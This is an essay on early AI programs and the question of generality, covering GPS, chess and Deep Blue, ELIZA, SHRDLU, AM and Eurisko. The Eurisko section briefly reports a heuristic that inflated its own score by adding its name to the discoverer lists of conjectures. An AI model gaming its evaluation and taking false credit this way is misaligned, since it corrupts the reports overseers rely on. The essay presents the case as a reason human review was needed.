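John McCarthy chose generality as the subject of his 1971 lecture for the Turing Award, a major prize in computing, but couldn't put the lecture into a form he thought fit to publish. He returned to the subject in *Generality in Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, 1986), with fifteen more years of results to draw on. He judged GPS unsuccessful as a general problem solver because problems don't generally take the form of changing one expression into another by a set of allowed rules, and because most of the knowledge people need for solving problems isn't easy to write as rules of that kind.

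Newell's guide supports the first objection. He explains there that the river crossings, one of the program's first two task types, were "not conveniently expressible" in the form he had used for logic, so he wrote a special routine to carry them out. A defender could reply, and may well be right, that an ingenious person can restate almost any problem as a change from one state to another, but the ingenuity would then come from the person.

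The second objection is harder to answer. McCarthy's example was the fact that two objects make a noise when they collide. You can use this fact to make a noise, to avoid making one, or to explain one you have heard. You can also use it to work out that two cars probably didn't crash, because you heard brakes but no impact. A GPS operator for knocking two objects together would cover only a small part of these uses.

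In 1986, McCarthy wrote that the lack of generality was obvious "even in 1958", but he was referring to AI programs as a whole, and GPS had barely begun by then. Hindsight may have influenced his account. There is earlier evidence, though, because Newell, who took a different approach to AI, dated McCarthy's call for more general programs to 1959.

McCarthy was promoting his own alternative, which was to write down common sense in formal logic so that any program could use it. By his own account this hadn't worked either. GPS had failed to achieve generality, but so had everyone else, and McCarthy called the problem "almost as unsolved as ever". An axiom that birds can fly, for example, needs exceptions for penguins, dead birds and birds with their feet in concrete, and a critic can always think of another.

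### What lasted

McCarthy credited GPS as the first system to separate the structure of goals and subgoals from the subject matter. The Logic Theorist's methods were all specific to logic, so a program for another subject would have needed new ones. With GPS, a programmer could keep the problem-solving part and replace the part about the subject.

Later researchers kept means-ends analysis and improved the descriptions it worked on. *STRIPS* (1971), by Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson, presented a planning program that combined the method with theorem proving, which let it work with much more complex models of the world than GPS could. Frustration with GPS also led Newell and Simon to programs made of separate if-then rules, each of which applies whenever its conditions hold. According to Laird and Rosenbloom, Newell's 1967 lectures on such rules influenced the builders of the earliest expert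 systems, programs that apply specialists' rules to one field and make no attempt to be general.

GPS's direct successor was Soar, which Newell, Laird and Rosenbloom developed from the early 1980s. Like GPS, it treats a problem as a search through possible states, but it stores its knowledge as if-then rules. When the rules don't settle what to do next, Soar sets up a subgoal by itself, and it can store the result as a new rule. This lets it learn from solving a problem, while GPS started afresh each time. In his memoir, Simon described "vast progress" towards a general theory of the mind over the thirty years that ended with Soar, though this is a friendly judgment, since he was Newell's closest collaborator.

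### The name and the claim

In his guide, Newell explained that "general" in the program's name expressed both an "aspiration" that GPS should handle a wide range of tasks and the fact that its organization was "task independent in many respects". Readers of the guide could see that in 1963 the method was largely general but the program handled only two types of task.

But the builders wanted more than a general method. According to Laird and Rosenbloom, Newell later described GPS both as a theory of how people solve problems and as an attempt to build "a general intelligent system". It's fair to say that GPS fell short of that aim, but not that its builders claimed to have succeeded, because they described its limits themselves and spent years working on them.

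Some later accounts make the claim look bigger than it was. In a textbook chapter that appears online as O'Reilly's *GPS*, Peter Norvig wrote that Simon was speaking "about his creation" when he said there were now machines that think, learn and create. But Simon said this in a November 1957 talk, when GPS was a flowchart about a month old, and he did not include it among the working programs he listed. C2 Wiki's *General Problem Solver* notes that Drew McDermott, a critic of grand program names, commented on the name GPS in 1976.

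Norvig accurately summarizes the idea behind the General Problem Solver as "a single computer program that could solve any problem, given a suitable description". The condition is easy to forget, but writing a suitable description was often the hardest part of the work.

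## Chess as a supposed test of general intelligence

The General Problem Solver needed a person to turn each task into states, operators and a goal. The rules of chess already determine every legal move and define checkmate, so a programmer could start on how to choose good moves. Chess also had a reputation as a game for powerful minds, and many people expected a machine that mastered it to be intelligent in other ways too.

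Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, proposed starting with chess because its moves and goal are sharply defined and because people generally think that skilful play requires "thinking". A machine that played well would therefore "force us either to admit the possibility of a mechanized thinking" or to restrict the concept of thinking further.

Shannon's dilemma is about whether machines can think, not how many things one machine can do. He hoped that chess would help with other problems, and he listed eight kinds of machine that he thought possible in the immediate future, including machines for routing telephone calls, translating languages, orchestrating a melody and making logical deductions. Each machine had its own job, though he expected the techniques to carry over from one to the next.

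In a 1958 paper on chess programs, Newell, Shaw and Simon wrote that anyone who devised a successful chess machine "would seem to have penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". The historian Ensmenger (2011), in *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, credits this line to a 1973 article by Simon and William Chase, but it appeared in the 1958 paper. He also points out that the three researchers wanted a program to make good moves for the right reasons, as a "deliberate attempt to simulate human thought processes". This makes their claim easier to defend, since a machine that played the way people do might reveal something about human thought. But when Simon predicted a few months earlier that a computer would be chess champion within ten years, he did not specify that it would have to play that way.

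Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), a popular book about minds, machines and self-reference, contains the clearest statement that champion chess requires a general mind. Hofstadter asked whether there would be chess programs that could beat anyone, and answered no. Some programs might beat anyone, he wrote, but they would be "programs of general intelligence" rather than just chess programs, and as temperamental as people. Asked for a game, such a program might reply that it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry. Davis quotes the passage in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*.

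Hofstadter reasoned that real intelligence depends on being able to "jump out of the system", which means stepping back from a task and looking at it from outside. If beating everyone at chess required this ability, the winning program would have it, and the ability would not be limited to chess. The argument's weak point is its premise about what chess requires, which Hofstadter presented as a speculation he might later change.

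According to Hoekenga's *Mind over Machine* (2007), Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, claimed in 1989 that a computer able to beat the champion could also write the best plays.

### How a program chooses a move

Chess involves no chance and no hidden information, so with perfect play every position is a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. In principle, a machine could find out which by following every line of play to the end, but Shannon showed that this would take far too long. A player typically has about 30 legal moves, so a move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a game of 40 moves by each side gives about 10¹²⁰. He wrote that a machine checking one line every microsecond would take over 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move, though his figures actually give about 10¹⁰⁶ years.

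A practical program therefore looks a few moves ahead and uses a formula, called an evaluation function, to estimate how good the resulting positions are. In Shannon's example, a queen is worth 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1. The program subtracts half a point for each pawn with certain weaknesses, such as having no friendly pawn on a neighbouring file, and adds a tenth of a point for each available legal move. It then subtracts Black's total from White's. If White has an extra knight, Black has an extra pawn, one of White's pawns is weak and White has ten more legal moves, the score is 3 − 1 − 0.5 + 1 = 2.5, which favours White.

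The program then uses minimax search, which means choosing a move by looking ahead and assuming that the opponent always replies as well as possible. Shannon's illustration has three moves for White and three replies to each. The lowest scores in this version are his, and the other six scores are invented:

| White's move | First reply | Second reply | Third reply | Lowest score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
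| A | +4 | +1 | +6 | +1 |
| B | −7 | +2 | +8 | −7 |
| C | +3 | −6 | +5 | −6 |

Black wants a low score, so Black's best reply would lead to +1 after move A, −7 after B and −6 after C. White should choose A, which has the highest of these three scores. Move B could lead to +8, the best score in the table, but only if Black blunders.

Alpha-beta pruning finds the same move by scoring six positions instead of nine. Once the program has scored the replies to A, White is guaranteed at least +1. Black's first reply to B is worth −7, so B must be worse than A, and the program skips the other two replies. The first reply to C is worth +3, so C might still be better than A, but the second is worth −6 and the program skips the third. "Alpha" is the score White is already guaranteed, and "beta" is the corresponding limit for Black, which the program uses to skip branches in deeper trees.

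The reduction grows rapidly with the depth of the search. With 30 legal moves at every turn, looking ahead three moves by each side produces 30⁶, or 729 million, final positions. If the program tries the best moves first, alpha-beta pruning reduces this to about 54,000. Most programs for two-player games combine minimax with alpha-beta pruning, according to the Computer History Museum's *The Minimax Algorithm and Alpha-Beta Pruning*.

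A search that stops at a fixed depth can end in the middle of an exchange. If it stops just after White captures a queen, the program counts White as a queen ahead, even if Black is about to recapture. Shannon therefore proposed applying the formula only to quiet positions, where no exchange is in progress.

Shannon called a program that examines every move to a set depth "type A". He preferred "type B", which would follow only the promising lines, as a strong human player does.

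Ensmenger notes that the evaluation function is the only part of the minimax approach that needs much knowledge of chess. The search procedure works just as well for checkers, so minimax, like means-ends analysis, is more general than the programs that use it.

### Deep Blue

IBM's Deep Blue used minimax and alpha-beta pruning, and the 1997 machine examined about 200 million positions a second. It had 30 processors, each with 16 chips designed to generate moves and score positions. Its builders tuned the evaluation function by hand, with advice from grandmasters. It also had an opening book for the first few moves, which the computer scientist Korf calls a "rote table of moves" in *Does Deep-Blue use AI?*.

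The machine could examine some 36 billion positions in the three minutes or so it had for each move, according to the Washington Examiner's *Be Afraid* (1997), a commentary on the match. If there were 30 legal moves at each turn, plain minimax could search about seven turns ahead, counting both players' turns. Perfect pruning would extend this to almost 14 turns, or seven moves by each side, which fits the average depth of six to eight moves that Ensmenger gives.

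Kasparov won the first match against Deep Blue, in February 1996, by four points to two. But he lost the opening game, after the machine offered a pawn for no immediate return. He thought a computer would never make such a move, because the benefits seemed too distant to calculate. In Time's *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence*, he wrote that he could "smell" this intelligence across the table. He later learned that Deep Blue had calculated the line to the point where it won the pawn back, six moves on, so the move was not a real sacrifice.

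The explanation reassured Kasparov, and he exploited the machine's weaknesses. In one game he slightly changed the order of moves in a well-known opening. The machine could not match the new position to similar ones in its database and failed to find a good plan, though the change would hardly have bothered a human player.

Davis, writing after this match, thought it refuted Hofstadter's prediction but supported his deeper point. Deep Blue could "generate a next move of extraordinary quality", but it couldn't say what checkmate is or whether a bishop on a black square could ever reach a white one. Kasparov had won by stepping outside the game and working out where his opponent was weak. Davis accepted that a later program might win without this power of abstraction, but argued that a reasoner with it would still be far more adaptable.

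The later program took 15 months to develop. In May 1997 Deep Blue beat Kasparov, winning two games, losing one and drawing three. The match was level before the last game, in which Kasparov played his opening moves in the wrong order. Deep Blue's opening book contained the right response, and Kasparov resigned after 19 moves.

### What a win is evidence of

Suppose someone knows only that a machine has beaten the world chess champion. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the machine has general intelligence from three numbers: the probability they would have assigned to this before learning the result, the chance that a general machine plays chess at champion level, and the chance that a narrow one does.

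The following numbers are illustrative, not estimates. Imagine 2,000 machines, of which 5%, or 100, are general. Half of the general machines play champion chess, which makes 50. The probability that a winner is general then depends on how many of the 1,900 narrow machines also succeed:

| Share of narrow machines that succeed | Narrow winners | General winners | Probability that a winner is general |
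| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0 | 50 | 100% |
| 1% | 19 | 50 | 72% |
| 10% | 190 | 50 | 21% |
| 50% | 950 | 50 | 5% |
| 80% | 1,520 | 50 | 3% |

The second row, for example, is 50 ÷ (50 + 19) = 0.72. The first row corresponds to Hofstadter's prediction that no program built only for chess would succeed. If narrow machines succeed as often as general ones, a win leaves the probability of generality at 5%. If they succeed more often, a win slightly lowers it. This could easily happen, because a team that puts all its money and hardware into chess has an advantage over one whose machine must also discuss poetry.

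It was a mistake to infer general intelligence from a machine's skill at chess. The inference assumed that narrow machines would hardly ever play well, which was natural because every strong player anyone had met was a person, and people who play chess well can do many other things. Employers relied on this connection too. Ensmenger reports that early advertisements for programmers asked for an aptitude for chess, and that one of IBM's first programmers was a US Open champion. But the connection needn't hold for a machine that chooses its moves differently from people.

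Evidence against the assumption had been building for years. A program reached master strength by the early 1980s, and another, Deep Thought, beat a grandmaster in a tournament in 1988. Both relied on search. By 1996 it was hard to justify giving a narrow machine only a 1% chance. Davis recalled finding Hofstadter's prediction far-fetched even in 1979, though he admitted that hindsight might be deceiving him.

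Anyone who knew how Deep Blue worked did not need this calculation. Its builders had given it only a way to choose chess moves, so the probability that it was general was practically zero both before and after the match. The win could change only people's estimate of how often narrow machines succeed at chess.

The roboticist Hans Moravec had already offered an explanation for this misjudgment. In *Mind Children* (1988), he made the observation now called Moravec's paradox, that it is comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, and very hard to give them a one-year-old's ability to see and move around. He argued that perception and movement feel effortless because evolution has refined them over hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is a recent addition that people do slowly and badly. If he was right, the difficulty people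 have with chess is better evidence about human brains than about how much general intelligence the game needs.

I. J. Good similarly ranked a lizard's intelligence above skill at checkers. But the paradox is only a rule of thumb, since some abstract tasks, such as finding original mathematical proofs, were also too hard for computers for decades.

### The verdicts

According to Korf, IBM's website for the matches had a list of frequently asked questions in which IBM answered "no" to whether Deep Blue used artificial intelligence. This denial was probably not a reaction to winning, since much of Korf's paper treats a win in the 1997 rematch as only a possibility.

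Korf thought IBM was equating AI with the imitation of human thought. Joe Hoane, one of Deep Blue's programmers, seems to have used the same definition. When someone asked him how much of the work had gone into emulating human thinking, he replied that none had and added, "It is not an artificial intelligence project in any way." By that definition he was right, since Deep Blue examined 200 million positions a second, which no human can do.

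Korf objected that AI has always included methods that no human mind could use. AI researchers had developed alpha-beta pruning and heuristic evaluation in the 1950s, largely for problems like chess, and he wrote that if any technique deserves to be called AI, "this one does". He suspected that IBM was avoiding the term "AI" because broken promises had tainted it. The website instead gave some credit to expert systems because of the opening book, although the book was just a list of moves with no rules. Korf feared that if every successful branch of AI took another name, only the failures would still be called AI.

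He was right about where the methods came from. But his argument is about which field should get the credit, and a product of AI research can still be narrow. IBM now views the name more favorably. Its company history page *Deep Blue* presents the win as a sign of a future in which supercomputers and AI "could simulate human thinking".

Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, addressed the question of generality more directly in a *New York Times* article three days after the match. In the longer version, *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (McDermott, 1997), he admitted he had been wrong to tell his students a year earlier that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players. But he considered breadth the essence of intelligence, and he called Deep Blue unintelligent "because it is so narrow". It could win at chess but could not recognize a chess piece, pick one up, or talk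 about the game it had just won.

He rejected the more popular argument that Deep Blue was unintelligent because it searched "blindly" through millions of moves. He argued that any explanation of intelligence must eventually break intelligence down into small steps that are not themselves intelligent. Each neuron in a brain, for example, does something simple without understanding chess.

People have little idea how they think. McDermott supposed that a grandmaster's skill comes from comparing the position with 10,000 others. The grandmaster notices only the right comparison coming to mind, so we call it insight. If a computer did the same thing, we could watch it check the 10,000 positions one at a time, and we would call the process mechanical.

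This is a good reply to the claim that brute force alone rules out intelligence, but it doesn't show that all methods of playing chess are equally useful elsewhere. A method that recognizes patterns or learns from experience might carry over to other tasks, while a fast chess chip can only play chess. How a machine reaches its moves therefore matters for judging how general it is, even if it doesn't settle whether the machine thinks.

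*Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*, a February 1996 *New York Times* report published in The Spokesman-Review, gives both sides of the argument over whether Deep Blue thinks. Herbert Simon said, "I would call what Deep Blue does thinking", because it combined brute force with the ability to discard useless possibilities. He admitted that he had wrongly expected computers to match the best players through selectivity rather than brute force. John Searle responded, "Baloney". He compared Deep Blue to a pocket calculator and said that human intelligence requires consciousness.

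Simon and Searle were repeating an older disagreement, and neither's answer concerns the breadth of a machine's abilities. Even the most excited commentary treated breadth as a separate question. *Be Afraid*, a Washington Examiner piece, declared that Deep Blue had passed the Turing test, in which a machine has to be indistinguishable from a person, in the second game of the 1997 match. But it also called the restriction to chess "a very big caveat" and said that a more general intelligence might take decades.

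Deep Blue's builders and critics described it as a chess machine from the beginning, so their view of the machine did not have to change. People instead stopped regarding chess as a test of general intelligence.

### Hofstadter changes his mind

In February 1996, when Deep Blue had won a single game against Kasparov but had not yet won a match, Hofstadter told the *New York Times*, "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." (Ensmenger presents the remark as a response to Deep Blue's 1997 match victory.) Hofstadter added that Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, but that a chess player can bypass deep thinking "the way you can fly without flapping your wings".

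McDermott used the same comparison a year later to reach almost the opposite conclusion. He wrote that anyone who denies that Deep Blue thinks about chess might as well deny that airplanes fly, since their wings don't flap. Hofstadter had likened playing chess to flying and thinking to flapping, so a machine could play without thinking. McDermott instead likened thinking to flying, with the human way of thinking as only one way to do it. Of the two options in Shannon's dilemma, McDermott chose to accept a small amount of mechanized thinking, calling the machine a "little bit" intelligent, while Hofstadter restricted the concept of thinking so that chess no longer required it.

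Hofstadter had predicted that no program built only for chess could beat everyone, and such programs were about to do it. Changing his mind about what chess requires was the right response to that evidence, though it can look like the AI effect because he lowered his opinion of chess just as a machine became good at it. The Spokesman-Review also reports that he now ranked chess below music and literature, which he said require a soul. His claim that music needs a soul was a new speculation, with no better support than his old one about chess.

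In the preface to the anniversary edition of *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter discussed whether to revise the book. He was tempted to update his prediction about chess, which *Why being stranded is so inspiring*, a review in Times Higher Education, called "completely wrong", but he left the text alone. By 2007 he was saying that he would never have expected "a rather boring kind of chess program architecture" to defeat a champion. He accepted that it had, but still thought that such a program had no intelligence.

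In a 2023 interview about language models, Hofstadter listed Kasparov's defeat among the events that had shaken his belief that machines were very far from rivalling the human mind. In 1996 he had taken Deep Blue's success as a lesson about chess, but by 2023 he also saw it as an early sign of how quickly computers would advance. These conclusions are compatible, because a narrow machine can still be evidence of rapid progress.

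### Racing fruit flies

The belief that chess measured intelligence also affected which programs people built. In 1965 the Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod called chess the *Drosophila* of AI, after the fruit fly that geneticists study because it is simple and breeds quickly. Ensmenger argues that chess suited researchers for practical as well as scientific reasons. It had a written notation, a large literature, numerical ratings and regular tournaments, so programmers could show progress from one year to the next more clearly than researchers in most other areas of AI.

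Critics and supporters of AI also used chess results against each other. When the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published his critique of AI in 1965, he mocked a chess program that had lost to a ten-year-old. AI researchers then arranged for him to play a newer program from MIT, which beat him. A professional bulletin announced that a ten-year-old could beat the machine, "But the Machine Can Beat Dreyfus". Dreyfus had never claimed to be good at chess, and his defeat was irrelevant to his argument about the limits of computers.

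Chess programs were judged by their tournament results, and those using minimax did best. Minimax was easy to program and hard to break, and in 1976 one chess program fitted into about a thousand bytes of memory. After a program using minimax with alpha-beta pruning won the main American computer chess championship in the early 1970s, programmers almost completely gave up on type B programs, which searched only the most promising moves.

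Looking one turn further ahead in chess multiplies a minimax program's work by about 30, or by five or six with the best possible pruning, so doubling a computer's speed adds only a fraction of a turn. Ensmenger's claim that minimax performance "scales linearly" with processing power is therefore misleading. Chess programs improved steadily because computers got exponentially faster, so minimax programs could keep winning without any new ideas about intelligence.

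After Deep Blue's 1997 match against Garry Kasparov, John McCarthy complained in *Science* that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding fruit flies for racing. There would be some science, he wrote, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies". Ensmenger writes that computers got much better at chess, "but increasingly no one much cared". He agrees that computer chess produced little fundamental theory and argues that it drew researchers away from more general methods.

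He makes a strong case that minimax crowded out other ways of programming chess. The evidence that chess held back AI as a whole is weaker, because many researchers in the same decades worked on language, robots and expert systems, and nobody knows what the chess programmers would have achieved otherwise. Korf would also disagree that chess contributed so little, since he counts heuristic search, which developed around such games, among the basic techniques of AI.

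Some researchers hoped that Go would be a better research subject than chess, because it offers too many moves for minimax to work well. When Ensmenger wrote in 2011, the best Go programs played like advanced amateurs. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016, and its successor AlphaZero gave researchers the more general method they had hoped to get from studying games.

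## Small demonstration worlds and hidden human help

A chess program had to beat opponents who were trying to win, so people could easily see how well it played. Many other AI programs of the 1960s and 1970s became famous through demonstrations, such as a printed conversation or a list of discoveries. A demonstration shows what a program did with inputs its builder chose, and readers have to guess what it would do with others. Many readers overestimated what ELIZA, SHRDLU and AM could do.

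### ELIZA

Joseph Weizenbaum of MIT wrote ELIZA to hold typed conversations in ordinary English. The program follows a script of keywords, each with rules for turning the user's sentence into a reply. The DOCTOR script, which made ELIZA famous, imitates a psychotherapist who reflects patients' words back to them.

Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, printed a sample conversation and the whole DOCTOR script, so readers can trace the replies by hand. At one point the user types, "Well, my boyfriend made me come here." The program deals with this as follows:

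1. It reads from left to right. When it reaches the comma it has found no keyword, so it throws away "Well".
2. It changes "my" to "your" and "me" to "you", which gives "your boyfriend made you come here".
3. "My" is also the highest-ranking keyword in the sentence, so the program turns to the rules for "my".
4. The first rule needs a family word, such as "mother" or "father", somewhere after "your". The script doesn't list "boyfriend" as a family word, so this rule fails.
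5. The next rule accepts any sentence that contains "your". It splits the sentence into the words before "your" (here there are none), "your" itself, and the words after it.
6. The first reply listed under that rule is "your" followed by the words after it, so ELIZA prints "Your boyfriend made you come here".

ELIZA also stored another version of this sentence for later. At the end of the conversation, the user, who had been describing a father who was afraid of everybody, typed the single word "Bullies". Because this was not a keyword, ELIZA printed the stored sentence, which asked whether that had anything to do with the fact that "your boyfriend made you come here". The question looks like a therapist's insight into how the father and the boyfriend are connected.

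Weizenbaum wanted readers to see that ELIZA only appeared intelligent. He wrote that once someone explains how such a program works "its magic crumbles away", and that few programs needed explaining more. He had ELIZA play a therapist because a therapist can answer a patient who mentions a boat ride with "Tell me about boats" without seeming to know nothing about them. The patient assumes that the question has a purpose, and so supplies the intelligence that the program lacks.

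A year later, Weizenbaum (1967) told the now best-known story about ELIZA in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*. His secretary had watched him work on the program and knew it was a machine, but after typing a few sentences she asked him to leave the room. He took this as a sign of how well ELIZA kept up "the illusion of understanding". By 1976, in *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he was writing that brief contact with the program could cause "powerful delusional thinking" in normal people.

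The secretary's request is weak evidence of a delusion, because people also want privacy when they write in a diary, and they don't believe the diary understands them. Weizenbaum's 1966 remark that some subjects were "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human is stronger evidence, though he gave no numbers. The sociologist Sherry Turkle later found that many users avoided questions that would confuse the program, to keep the illusion going. She popularized the term "ELIZA effect" for the tendency to credit a program with more understanding than it has because its output looks human.

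Weizenbaum never took ELIZA for a general intelligence. He wrote that the crucial test of understanding is whether someone can draw valid conclusions from what they are told, and ELIZA discarded nearly everything users told it. Its method was somewhat more general than the DOCTOR script, since scripts were separate from the program and people had written others in Welsh and German. The largest script at the time had about 50 keywords.

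He also built a version meant to reveal misunderstandings instead of hiding them. When a user gave the radius of a ball and asked for its area, this version first checked whether it should treat the ball as a sphere. It was more useful than DOCTOR but seemed much less clever. Its script had about a dozen main keywords, and Weizenbaum noted that it could not handle a sentence about what "the call of the sea" means, though DOCTOR perhaps could. DOCTOR appeared to cope with almost any subject because it never had to act on what the user said.

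Lane, Hay and colleagues found an original printout of ELIZA in Weizenbaum's archives at MIT and got the program running again on a simulated 1960s computer (*ELIZA Reanimated*, 2025). Anyone can now try it with sentences Weizenbaum didn't choose.

### SHRDLU's table of blocks

SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd wrote for his doctorate at MIT, was a far more serious attempt at understanding language. When Winograd told it to grasp "the pyramid" when there were several, it replied that it didn't understand which pyramid he meant. To give that answer, the program had to connect the word "the" with its record of the objects.

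Those objects made up a microworld, a small artificial setting in which people build and show a program. SHRDLU's had a simulated table with coloured blocks, pyramids and a box, and a simulated arm to move them. Winograd's example "Pick up a big red block" shows how the parts of the program work together. The grammar part recognizes a command with a verb and an object. The meaning part turns "a big red block" into a small procedure that searches the table for something that is a block, is red and is big. The planning part then works out how to pick it up. A green block is on top of it, so the program sets a subgoal of clearing it, finds an empty space and moves the green block there first. The program records these goals, which lets it answer questions about why it did something.

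The parts could also exchange information before the program had finished analysing a sentence. "Put the blue pyramid on the block in the box" can mean that the pyramid is already on the block and should go in the box, or that the block is in the box and the pyramid should go on top of it. SHRDLU could check the table while it was still analysing the grammar. If it found no blue pyramid on a block, it dropped the first reading.

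This worked because SHRDLU had a complete description of its world and Winograd had written a procedure for each word to suit it. His *Understanding Natural Language* (1972) gives an example that requires knowledge from outside that world. City councillors refused demonstrators a permit because "they" feared violence, or because "they" advocated revolution. Readers can tell that "they" means the councillors in the first case and the demonstrators in the second only because they know how each group usually behaves. A list of everything in the room would not supply this knowledge, and there is no obvious limit to how many such facts a program might need. For each new subject, someone would have had to write more procedures by hand and make them work with all the old ones.

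In a 1991 oral history interview, Winograd said that he had worked through SHRDLU's dialogue line by line. The program had some chance of answering other questions close to those in the dialogue, but he had never tried to make it good enough to hand to someone else. He said the pressure was to have something to demonstrate, and he thought this had hurt AI by producing "Potemkin villages", impressive fronts with too little behind them.

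Winograd and Fernando Flores had already argued more broadly in *Understanding Computers and Cognition* (1986) that understanding language depends on a shared background that nobody can fully spell out for a program. The interview is better evidence about SHRDLU, because in it Winograd was describing what he had done. The background is hard to write down, as they argued, but today's language models learn much of it from text.

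### AM and the language it was written in

Douglas Lenat's AM, short for Automated Mathematician, seemed to avoid the problem of chosen inputs because nobody gave it a question to answer. Lenat had been disappointed by his previous program, a group of simulated experts. It wrote a well-known AI program but "couldn't do anything else", he told Johnson (1984) in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*. He decided that knowing the goal in advance had made it too easy to reach, so he designed AM to look for interesting ideas in mathematics and pursue whatever it found, with no set goal.

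AM started with 115 concepts from set theory, the study of collections of things. These included equality and union, which combines two sets into one. AM used about 250 heuristics to suggest tasks, such as finding examples of a concept or generalizing a concept that had few examples. It kept the tasks in a queue with the reasons for doing each, took the most promising one, and used other heuristics to evaluate how interesting the results were.

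The program got from sets to the natural numbers. The union of sets led it to addition, and addition led it to multiplication. One heuristic was to study the inverse of an interesting function, which led it from multiplication to divisors. Another was to look at extreme cases, which led it to numbers with only two divisors, the primes. AM then found that the even numbers in its examples were sums of two primes, the pattern that Goldbach's conjecture describes. It also produced many useless concepts, such as an operation that tests whether two things are equal and then inserts the answer, "true" or "false", into a third.

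In *Automated Theory Formation in Mathematics* (1977), Lenat reported that the program AM rediscovered hundreds of common concepts in an hour, along with theorems such as unique factorization, which says that every whole number above one is a product of primes in just one way. AM had only noticed these theorems as patterns, since it could not prove anything. It still caused excitement, and Haase recalled in *Discovery Systems* (1987) that AM had seemed to bring "the dream of super-intelligent machines to our doorstep".

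According to Johnson, the share of good concepts AM produced fell from 62.5% to less than 10% after the first 200 or so discoveries, and the program began defining concepts such as numbers that are both odd and even. Lenat added heuristics about numbers, but they helped only slightly.

In *AM: A Case Study in AI Methodology* (1984), Graeme Ritchie and Keith Hanna compared Lenat's general account of the program with the details in his thesis and argued that the two didn't match. Lenat had described a simple, uniform search, but some important steps, including the one that led to numbers, seemed to rely on special-purpose rules. Readers therefore couldn't tell how much of the program's success came from the method he described.

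Lenat and Brown gave a different explanation in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, one that Lenat had already set out in *EURISKO* (1983). AM stored each concept as a short piece of code in the programming language Lisp and made new concepts by altering that code. Lisp has close ties to mathematics, so a small change to the code for one mathematical idea often produced the code for another.

For example, a short Lisp function can test whether two lists are equal by checking that their first items match and then applying itself to the rest of each list. If AM deletes the check on the first items, the function only tests whether both lists end at the same time, and so whether they have the same length, which is close to the idea of number. A similar deletion in, say, a program that processes tax returns would almost certainly just break it.

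Lenat found this out when he applied the same operations to heuristics, hoping the program would learn better ones. The operations "almost always produced useless (often worse than useless) new rules". He had to design a new language that split each heuristic into many small labelled parts before changes to heuristics often made sense.

AM's results keep some value despite the good match between Lisp and elementary mathematics, since human mathematicians also benefit from good notation. But before the search could work in another subject, someone would have to find a language that suited that subject equally well, which is a large part of the work of discovery. *GPS* users faced the same difficulty when they had to choose states and operators.

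The machine-learning researcher Tom Dietterich called AM a success in its behaviour but a "methodological failure", because nobody had run follow-up studies to find out what caused its successes and failures. This is a little unfair to Lenat, who spent years on the question. Haase considered Lenat's efforts unusual in a field that normally dropped a project after "a brief moment in the limelight". But Lenat mostly investigated by building a new program, rather than by removing parts of AM and seeing what it could still do. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) uses AM to argue for this kind of test in place of an observer's impression that "something new emerged".

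### Eurisko's fleets

The new program was Eurisko, which could alter its own heuristics as well as its other concepts. Its best-known success was in Traveller, a war game in which players spend an imaginary trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships. In July 1981 its fleet won the national tournament. Most entrants had about 20 ships, each with one enormous gun, while Eurisko had 96, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. The organizers changed the rules for 1982, but Eurisko won again. Lenat told Johnson that the organizers then said they would end the tournaments if he entered and won a third time.

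Lenat was frank about his own part in this win, which people often describe as a machine beating humans. He added 146 concepts by hand to describe the game, each about half a page long, and supplied a sensible starting fleet. The program then simulated battles and learned from them. After about every 12 hours of computing, he reviewed the results, deleted heuristics he thought were bad and rewarded those he liked. The program ran for about 1,300 hours, which suggests roughly a hundred such reviews. He put the credit at "about 60/40% Lenat/Eurisko" and said neither could have won alone.

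The reviews mattered because Eurisko could go badly wrong. One new heuristic quickly reached almost the highest possible score, and Lenat at first couldn't see why. It was looking for valuable conjectures and adding its own name to their lists of discoverers.

Lenat credited Eurisko with all the innovative designs, and there is no particular reason to doubt him. Many of them exploited loopholes in the rules. A hit on a ship's crew reduced it to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed a crew of 99 and gave them 101, so the first hit made no difference. Lenat admitted that little of this applied to real naval design. A similar but less extreme fleet came second in 1981, so another entrant had apparently found part of the idea without Eurisko.

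Eurisko was broader than AM. Lenat tried it on eight subjects, and in chip design it found a compact circuit element that could do two logical operations at once, but only after a Stanford engineer decided that the program was working at too low a level and the team changed how it described circuits. In set theory and number theory it found no powerful new heuristics for either subject, and in Go the quality of its play was "never very high". Alex_Altair, Swimmer963 and cubefox say in an article on the forum LessWrong that the need to enter new concepts and heuristics for each subject led Lenat to start Cyc, his project to write down common sense.

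For decades outsiders could not check any of this, because Lenat kept Eurisko's code private and later said that he had no copy. In November 2023, a few months after Lenat died, White_Flame announced in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO found in public archives* that the files had turned up in a Stanford archive, where a password had protected them during Lenat's lifetime. A programmer called seveno4 has since got Eurisko running and published instructions.

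The recovery shows that Eurisko was a real, working program, which some people had doubted. It has not settled how much of the Traveller victory was due to the program, and the 60/40 split of credit is still only Lenat's estimate. If the Traveller files are complete, someone could now test it by running Eurisko from the original starting fleet without the morning reviews.

### What the critics said

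Hubert Dreyfus had objected to the reasoning behind such demonstrations before Winograd began SHRDLU. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a report for the RAND Corporation, he wrote that work on game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition had early success and then stagnated. Researchers counted each new program as progress towards intelligence, but he wrote that by that standard the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards reaching the moon.

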